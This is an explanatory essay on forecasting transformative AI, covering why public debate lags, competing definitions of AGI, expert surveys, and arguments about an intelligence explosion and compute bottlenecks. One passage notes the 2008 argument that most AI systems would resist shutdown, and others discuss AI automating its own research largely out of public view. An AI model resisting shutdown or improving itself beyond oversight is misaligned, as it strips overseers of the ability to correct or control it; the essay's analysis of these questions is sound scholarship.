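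Later research also limits what the smoke experiment can explain. The textbook cites a 2011 analysis of more than 105 studies, which confirmed that people help less when others are present but found a smaller effect when the need for help was obvious. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies, and security footage from three countries shows somebody stepping in about nine times out of ten. AI is more like the smoke experiment, because people disagree about whether there is an emergency. But the experiment involved strangers in a room for a few minutes, and applying it to a public debate that has gone on for years is an untested analogy.

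Still, the embarrassment is real. In April 2022 a post on the online forum LessWrong, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), urged the leaders of effective altruism, a charitable movement concerned with AI risk, to act as if AGI were close. The writer soon withdrew it, called it "rash and ill-conceived," apologized to everyone, and invited readers to think less of his or her opinions in future. The writer also had practical reasons for the retraction, but stood by the estimate of how likely AGI was.

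ChatGPT came out seven months later. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people thought it had features of a fire alarm because it made the public much more aware of AI. It made the subject easier to raise, but it did not produce agreement. According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, dismissing language models was still more the norm than the exception shortly after the launch.

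After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing it to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, responded with an essay called "Superintelligence is coming," according to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*. Yet Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers it equally possible that the skill behind the proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

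By Yudkowsky's standard, there has still been no fire alarm. People can now say in public that AGI is close without much risk of ridicule, and members of Congress did so in September, but there is no agreement that it is. He predicted in his essay that disagreement would continue even after such talk became acceptable, which makes his claim hard to refute. Grace's account fits events so far better, because concern has grown a great deal without any agreed signal.

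### Unequal access

Many people have never used the best AI. Some use older or cheaper models, or settings that give a model little time to reason, and may conclude from a bad answer that AI in general can't do the task. Even researchers often use older models, and GPT-4o was still the most common choice in papers on AI in early 2026. The strongest models may not be available to the public. OpenAI had not released the model that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and Anthropic redacted the key evidence from METR's report on how fast the company's research was going.

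Yudkowsky argues in his essay that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed team is ready, but everyone else predicts its timing from what they themselves know. Fermi's reactor ran in a squash court at the University of Chicago without most physicists knowing, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

The Riemann proof is a recent example. CzechCrunch reports that Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, so he probably started in early October. That month, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI companies were working on the problem as hard as they could, but he did not expect a solution before 2050. Tao is among the best mathematicians alive and follows AI closely, but he could not see the work inside Anthropic.

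However, access can't explain all of his error. Alpöge may not have known in early October that he would succeed either. A laboratory's lead of a few months can make the public's forecasts wrong by a few months, but the forecasts for mathematics were wrong by decades. People outside the labs must also have expected too little of future models, whatever they knew about the current ones.

Company leaders have made more accurate forecasts than the public, which fits the theory that access to stronger models matters. But leaders also have money at stake and some power to make their forecasts come true, so the comparison is weak evidence for it. A better test would be to give a random group of people the strongest available model for a month and compare their beliefs with those of people who kept their usual one. If the two groups ended up with similar views, unequal access would be a poor explanation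 for the public's part of the lag.

### Shifting standards

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. A 2013 book on judgment, which Meikle quotes, opens by describing face recognition as far beyond the most powerful computers. Two years later an AI beat people in an image recognition contest, and hardly anyone now treats recognizing a face as a sign of intelligence. People have also treated chess, Go, art and driving as signs that AGI was near, but AI has managed all of them and most people remain unconvinced that AGI is near.

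If people lower their opinion of each task as soon as AI succeeds at it, they will never think AI has made much progress. But Yudkowsky defends them. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and some impressive tasks turn out to have a simple shortcut. AI will tend to succeed at those first. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but more about how well a computer could play chess with methods that were useless for anything else. In his view, AlphaGo, which beat one of the best Go players in 2016, was different because it used fairly general methods. A fair judge would therefore revise their opinions of both the task and AI, and look at how the machine did it to decide which to revise more.

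The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem because people had named it in advance, as Mowshowitz points out in his post. Some mathematicians still thought little of the result. Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge had released 17 million lines of computer code, and his attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not answer "why?"

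This standard is old, and critics who held it before AI met the easier one have not moved the goalposts. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like this one because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. The critics can still be wrong about what the proof contains. James Maynard, who like Tao holds a Fields Medal, thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

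Examples like these can't show how common real goalpost-moving is. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people what an AI would have to do to count as intelligent, wait until AI does it, and then ask the same people again.

### Missing concepts

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, argued in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) that AI had reversed the usual order of ideas and technology. In his account, the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that printing then spread, whereas AI is a powerful technology that arrived before any philosophy to guide it. He also worried that AI would reach conclusions without being able to explain them in terms people understand. If he is right, people are slow to discuss AI well because they lack the concepts.

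The Riemann proof fits his worry closely. A computer can confirm every step, but when Alpöge released it, nobody could explain why the theorem is true. Wang described it as the work of an alien mind. People have long trusted experts they don't understand, but those experts could usually explain themselves to one another.

Some evidence also suggests that people lack stable concepts for future AI. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset was asked about every *task* instead and gave 44 years, even though doing every task should be at least as hard as doing every job. Because the wording was assigned at random, the difference must come from the question, which suggests that many respondents had no settled idea of what they were predicting.

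But useful concepts existed before Kissinger wrote. Karnofsky had defined transformative AI in 2016, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described an AI that, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware. Few people used these ideas at the time. Discussion may therefore have fallen behind mostly because the concepts had not spread, and perhaps people would not have wanted them until AI had done something impressive.

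### False alarms

People have heard confident predictions about AI before. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon claimed that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Earlier predictions that failed give people good reason to doubt new ones.

People can have good reason to discount enthusiasts' predictions about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will transform society within twenty years, and then hears an enthusiast predict that it will. Suppose also that enthusiasts would make this prediction 90% of the time if it were true. If they would make it only 5% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the estimate to 67%. But if they would make it half of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise only to 17%. In that case, a listener who barely reacts isn't biased, because the enthusiasts' record has made their predictions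 less informative.

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews how known biases might affect views of AI. It also says that people tend to give too little weight to base rates, such as how often similar projects have succeeded. Skeptics who remember the failed predictions are correcting for this bias.

Past false alarms justify doubt about predictions much better than doubt about results. Alpöge announced his proof without a traditional paper, so it was sensible to doubt it on November 20, but by the next day several independent programs had checked every step. Even Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, which calls the announcement a "sloppy, troll-y note," accepts that the result holds up. If people hold back because of past false alarms, evidence of this kind should persuade them quickly, as it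 did here. Those it doesn't persuade must have some other reason.

### Could ordinary users be right?

All six explanations assume that people underrate AI. But Defector says the recent breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science, for now, "don't matter for your life at all." Someone who judges AI by what it has changed at home and at work may know that it can prove theorems and still see no reason to talk about it. The economic evidence so far supports this judgment, since AI has done little for productivity.

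This is a sound judgment about the present, just as someone in the example of the disease whose cases double every day would be right, on day 27, that hardly anyone they knew was ill. But it's a poor guide to what AI can do, and to the future, because years can pass between a capability and its use.

Others argue that public discussion makes people overrate AI. Davies and Roy-Stang describe the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. Vivid and emotional stories come to mind easily, and so do claims that people have heard many times, including companies' advertising. AI's successes make better stories than its failures. Someone who reads only about solved problems won't learn that the best model solved just two of the 68 Erdős problems that researchers chose in advance. Psychologists have good experimental evidence for the heuristic in general,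 but Davies and Roy-Stang mostly propose ways to test whether it affects views of AI. It could also make people underrate AI, if the story that comes to mind is about a chatbot's absurd mistake.

The same person can easily underrate what the best AI systems can do and overrate how reliable an ordinary one is. A manager who has used AI only for emails might assume it can't do original mathematics, but also trust its summary of a contract without checking it, after reading how clever AI is. Researchers would miss this if they asked only whether AI is "more capable than people think", so they need to ask about the best performance and the typical performance separately.

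## How can one define a system that does not exist yet?

Researchers can test today's AI, but a forecast is about AI that does not exist yet. The forecaster therefore has to describe it clearly enough that people who disagree now would later agree on whether it had arrived.

"Artificial general intelligence" does poorly by this standard. The researchers in the Cybernews survey disagreed about whether AGI already existed, even though they all had the same definition. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. "You and I will probably not agree on the month or even the year," he told an interviewer, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* There are many other terms too, and LawAI's literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for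 advanced AI.

A target can also be easy to check and still be the wrong one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to verify, but a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "high-performance computers," initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. LawAI notes that computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

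Forecasters have mostly defined future AI systems by their effects on society, the tasks or jobs they could do, their ability compared with people's, or their role in AI research.

### Effects on society

Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions is a target of the first kind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found it too vague and proposed three levels. All three require *practically irreversible* change, which no group could undo even with the necessary will, knowledge and resources. Giving up electricity today, for instance, would probably kill a catastrophic number of people, because health care and trade depend on it. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

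*Narrowly transformative AI* changes mainly one part of society, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. AI-driven surveillance could change policing and privacy this way, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it might happen without further technical advances. *Transformative AI* changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of software that lets people operate computers through ordinary language. *Radically transformative AI* shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did. AI systems that together could replace most current jobs might have this effect.

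The names are confusing, because Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the highest of these levels, not the middle one that shares its name. But the levels help clarify what people are predicting. For example, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether AI would rank with electricity, it was asking about the middle level.

The levels are hard to use as forecasting targets because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each one by AI's *potential* to cause the change, since nobody can be sure in advance that it will. This makes a forecast almost impossible to score. Someone could claim today that current AI has the potential to transform the economy, and weak productivity figures wouldn't refute it. Dropping the word "potential" solves this problem, but then observers can confirm that AI has reached a level only after much of the change has happened. The lower levels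 are also unreliable warnings of the higher ones. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to anything broader, and AI might reach the highest level without passing through the others first.

### Tasks and occupations

People who survey AI researchers usually ask them what machines will be able to do. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. *Full automation of labor* is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

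The two targets, all tasks and all jobs, seem nearly equivalent. A truck driver's job consists of tasks such as driving, checking the load and dealing with breakdowns, and if machines can do every one of them, little seems to remain of the job. Weaker targets can differ more. If every job has 20 tasks and AI can do 95% of all tasks, scattered at random among the jobs, it can do every task in only about 36% of jobs (0.95²⁰). AI might therefore reach "most tasks" well before "most jobs," but this difference disappears at 100% of tasks.

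Yet the researchers' answers to the two questions were far apart, as they had been in the earlier survey that Yudkowsky cited. The combined forecast of the 1,714 who answered the question about tasks gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. The forecast of the 774 who answered the question about occupations gave even odds of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. In the 2022 survey the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

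Grace and colleagues do not know why. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answer, but that only gives the puzzle a name. They suggest several more specific reasons:

- Only the question about HLMI told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about full automation, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that might be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made the whole project seem harder.
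- People may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- They may have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone.

The first reason probably can't explain much of a 69-year gap, unless researchers thought a very long disruption was quite likely. The others are plausible. An experiment could distinguish between them by asking about full automation on its own, with the same assumption about science, and then asking people what they had imagined. For now, people can cite the same survey to claim that AI researchers expect machines to surpass human workers by 2047 or by 2116.

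The word "every" causes a further problem because nobody has a list of every task, so a skeptic can always propose one more. And since a single task that is hard to automate is enough to delay HLMI, AI could transform society long before HLMI arrives.

### Ability compared with people

A third approach replaces the single threshold with a scale. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. They assess what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it, and they don't require physical skills. A general system at level 1, "Emerging," is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. At level 2, "Competent," it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the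 90th percentile. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the top two levels require the 99th percentile and performance above all humans, respectively.

Because the rule concerns *most* tasks, excellent results on a few of them don't raise the level. Suppose a test covers ten tasks, and "most" means at least six. A system's level then depends only on its sixth-best task. One at the 95th percentile on five tasks and the 30th on the other five is only Emerging. Raising one of the weak tasks to the 50th percentile would make it Competent, but even superhuman performance on the five strong ones would not change its level.

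Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging and said that no public system had yet reached Competent, the level they think best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. The models of late 2026 are harder to classify, because a firm classification needs a standard set of tasks, and none exists. The Remote Labor Index offers limited evidence, since it covers only freelance projects, which are one kind of cognitive work. If the professionals it uses for comparison are typical, a Competent system should match them on more than half of the projects, and no reported score is that high.

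The scale also has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades, based on the breadth of tasks an AI agent has mastered.

*A Definition of AGI* turns the same general idea into a percentage. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human mental tests, and make each worth 10 points. They split those points among narrower abilities. In hearing, for example, GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech and 2 of 3 for the quality of its own voice, but none for rhythm or musical judgment.

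| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

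These scores date from October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The scale wouldn't measure some of that improvement, because it stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis couldn't score any higher there.

The total can also overstate how useful a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but 0% on storing memories. It would have a kind of amnesia and be far less useful than one would expect from its score. The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten scores equally. The researchers therefore recommend reporting all ten.

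Developers can partly compensate for a weak ability, for example by letting a model keep a huge amount of text in its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that creates an illusion of generality, and they expected it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. OpenAI's agents have since spent 88 hours solving the Navier-Stokes problem, so systems may be able to handle longer tasks than it seemed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Their approach seems better for predicting effects on society, since an employer cares whether the work gets done, not which ability did it.

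Burnell and colleagues' project is a successor to "Levels of AGI", also from Google DeepMind. They would give people and AI the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the share of people the AI outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. A system might beat the median person on all ten, or fall short on some. So far they have illustrated this only with hypothetical systems, because faculties such as attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests.

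Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare AI with people who have the relevant skill. Most adults can't program, for example, so an AI that writes mediocre code would outperform most of them and still be much worse than the median programmer.

### Roles in AI research

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has mostly abandoned the term AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead defines milestones by how much of an AI company's own work AI can take over. These milestones may matter more than equally difficult ones in other fields, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress in everything else.

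The first is the *automated coder*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers can still be useful at that point. Suppose they could produce 100 units of work a month without AI, AI could produce 110 without them, and together they produce 300. The company has reached the milestone, but laying off the engineers would cut its output from 300 units to 110.

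The *superhuman AI researcher* also needs research taste, or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with such an AI would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. That team would be much stronger than any company's real staff.

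The third milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI*, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project tests this by asking whether the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it appeared today, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half of the country's computing power for AI, but it need not do them all at once. Using today's jobs keeps the standard fixed, since jobs will change as AI spreads. Superintelligence requires a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

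All of these definitions are clear, but outsiders would struggle to tell when AI had met them. No company is likely to face the choice between firing every engineer and giving up AI, so someone has to estimate which it would choose. The best evidence is inside the companies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will become automated almost entirely out of public view, without any single recognizable event.

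Forecasters therefore need a stand-in that they can measure. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. But the forecasters had to guess which length corresponds to an automated coder. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, this change alone brings the automated coder about six months closer. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any finite length corresponds to an automated coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and they had begun to use other measures, including how much AI speeds up engineers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes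 a similar criticism. Changing one assumption about how time horizons grow could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

People can also agree on what a system must do and still mean different things by its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, which helps to prevent this confusion. A *capability* exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when the capability is part of widely used products or everyday work. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a large scale.

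Some disagreements disappear when forecasters name the stage they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both could be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist is predicting when it will transform work. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, and the same delay from 2030 would put the effects of AI between 2050 and 2070. However, companies can distribute software almost instantly, and capable AI might help with its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will hold.

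Asking two forecasters for all three dates can show whether they really disagree. If the economist also expects the capability by 2030, the two may not disagree. If the economist expects it in 2040, they disagree about how fast AI will advance. If they agree on the capability but not on when transformation begins, they disagree about how quickly companies and governments will change, which is more a question of economic history than of computer science.

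Many disputes remain after this treatment. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about Millennium problems was about a specific achievement, and the experts' answers still differed widely. The stages also don't automatically explain the gap between 2047 and 2116, because both of those questions were about feasibility, the first stage. They would explain it only if many people had answered the second question as though it were about deployment.

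### Uneven abilities

AI can excel at one task and do poorly at another that people find no harder. Researchers call this unevenness *jagged* capability. Models that can prove famous theorems, for example, still fail at much ordinary freelance work. This makes it hard to define AGI by any single threshold. If AGI requires matching an educated adult on every ability, a jagged system does not qualify, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes about the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Yet such a system could change science and the economy for years without meeting that definition.

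The verdict "not yet AGI" could also be falsely reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to launch sophisticated attacks on power grids, might come before AGI. Declaring that AGI has arrived, meanwhile, could cause needless panic. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive would be of little use in predicting what happens to jobs.

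One answer is to set a separate threshold for each task that matters. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do this in their safety policies, which tie stricter precautions to specific dangerous capabilities rather than to general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or automating more than half of AI research. Specific targets also make better forecasts because people can check them. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 separate tasks, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem, and we can now measure how wrong the forecast for that task was.

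Forecasters who use separate thresholds have to choose the tasks in advance and may leave out the one that turns out to matter. Separate thresholds also fit some questions badly. For example, whether a translator who loses her job to AI can find other work depends on how many other occupations AI can also do by then, which a test of translation doesn't measure. For questions like this, forecasters need a measure of breadth, but they don't need a single cutoff. They could use the AI Futures Project's test of remote jobs and ask when AI will be able to do 25%, 50% and 95% of them.

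## What can be worked out by argument before there is data?

Once people have defined a future AI system, they can try to deduce what would follow from building it. Two such deductions still shape the debate about transformative AI. The first, from 1965, is that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of intelligence. The second, from 2008, is that most AI systems would resist shutdown, even if their goals differed widely from one another. Nobody could test either deduction at the time, because nothing like these systems existed.

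### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
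4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Step 3 follows from the definition and the fact before it. Step 4 needs another premise, because each machine might be only slightly better than the one that designed it, and the improvements might shrink.

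The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to close this gap. In his version, people will build AI at the human level, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and superintelligence within decades of that. He allows for exceptions such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. His conclusion follows from his premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Chalmers thinks the most promising target is the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, one generation gains 10% in intelligence, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be smarter than the one before it, but none would ever be more than about 21% smarter than the designer of the first.

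The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad offers evidence against the thesis. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On problems such as chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

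This is a fair warning, but whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Even steady gains at chess eventually took computers past the world champion. Chalmers points out that the argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any ability that helps to increase itself, and programming is a plausible candidate. The explosion would then extend to other abilities only as far as they depend on programming.

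The argument doesn't imply a date either. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He also guessed that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry," which describes today's leading models well. Neither guess follows from his premises.

### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

More recent versions of the argument replace intelligence with the speed of AI research. Suppose AI does the research that improves AI, while the number of chips stays fixed. What matters then is whether each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the last. If the first takes 12 months, three cases look like this:

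| Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 2.9 months | 0.5 months | 39 months |
| As long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 25 months | 62 months | 26 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. Taken literally, this means that ability becomes infinite after 40 months. The calculation assumes that the ratio stays at 0.7 forever, which physical limits on computing rule out. A finite explosion could still matter, though. If the ratio held for only ten doublings, ability would grow about a thousandfold in little more than three years.

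People have sometimes used the idealized version as a forecast. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a series in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, so that the whole series takes four years. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, though he later stopped endorsing the estimate.

The ratio depends on two opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling requires more research than the last, but better AI also does research faster. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research and AI now works twice as fast, it takes 0.7 times as long as the last one. If it needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long. Good considered only the increase in speed, so his argument did not justify saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

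Reasoning alone can't determine which effect is stronger, but researchers have begun to estimate it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organization Forethought, compares past improvements in AI software with the growth in research effort behind them, and concludes that software has probably improved faster. If so, AI that did *all* of the research would speed up its own progress.

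Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked instead whether AI is already good enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their model, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, those points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Anthropic engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Even if the whole fourfold gain came during that period, it is only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

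They therefore concluded in September 2026 that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point was rising and could pass the threshold soon. They also think an acceleration might be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and much more slowly at messier work. Chalmers's point about dependent abilities raises the same possibility.

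Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does with each unit of computing power. Extra copies of an AI can't make up for skills it lacks. In his example, no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But giving AI new skills doesn't add researchers, because the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

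When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The result depended mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% is best read as a sign that nobody knows whether an explosion would occur. Both studies predate METR's November report, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

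### Bottlenecks

Skeptics often reply to Good that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose AI instantly does nine days' work of a ten-day research project, but the last day's work stays at human speed. The project still takes one day, so research goes at most ten times faster, however intelligent the AI becomes. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work instantaneous, the maximum speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a program gains from running on many processors.

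This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects unlimited progress from partial automation. It's much less reassuring in practice, because research that goes ten times faster makes a decade of progress in a year. The share of research left to humans may also shrink, and at 99% automation the limit is a hundredfold speedup. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does quite all of the research, but an explosion is still possible if the human share falls quickly enough.

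Computing power may be a harder bottleneck to remove than human labor. Researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea for improving AI works, and experiments need chips. A million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a formula that economists use for production with two inputs. Here they are computing power *C* and research labor *L*, both set to 1 today:

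speed of progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. In that case, even unlimited superintelligent labor would make progress only about six times faster. With ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and across economic estimates of ρ it ranges from about 2 to 100 times.

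Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The figures come from cases where the ratio of labor to equipment changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. And AI researchers have options that a washing machine factory lacks, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early.

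More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and these won't need less computing power if the largest models keep growing. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell. This is its most persuasive point because it relies on evidence from AI rather than a comparison with factories. Even so, Forethought gave only a 10–40% chance that AI could become 100,000 times more efficient at using computing power within a year without new hardware.

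*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) addresses this question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries during that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

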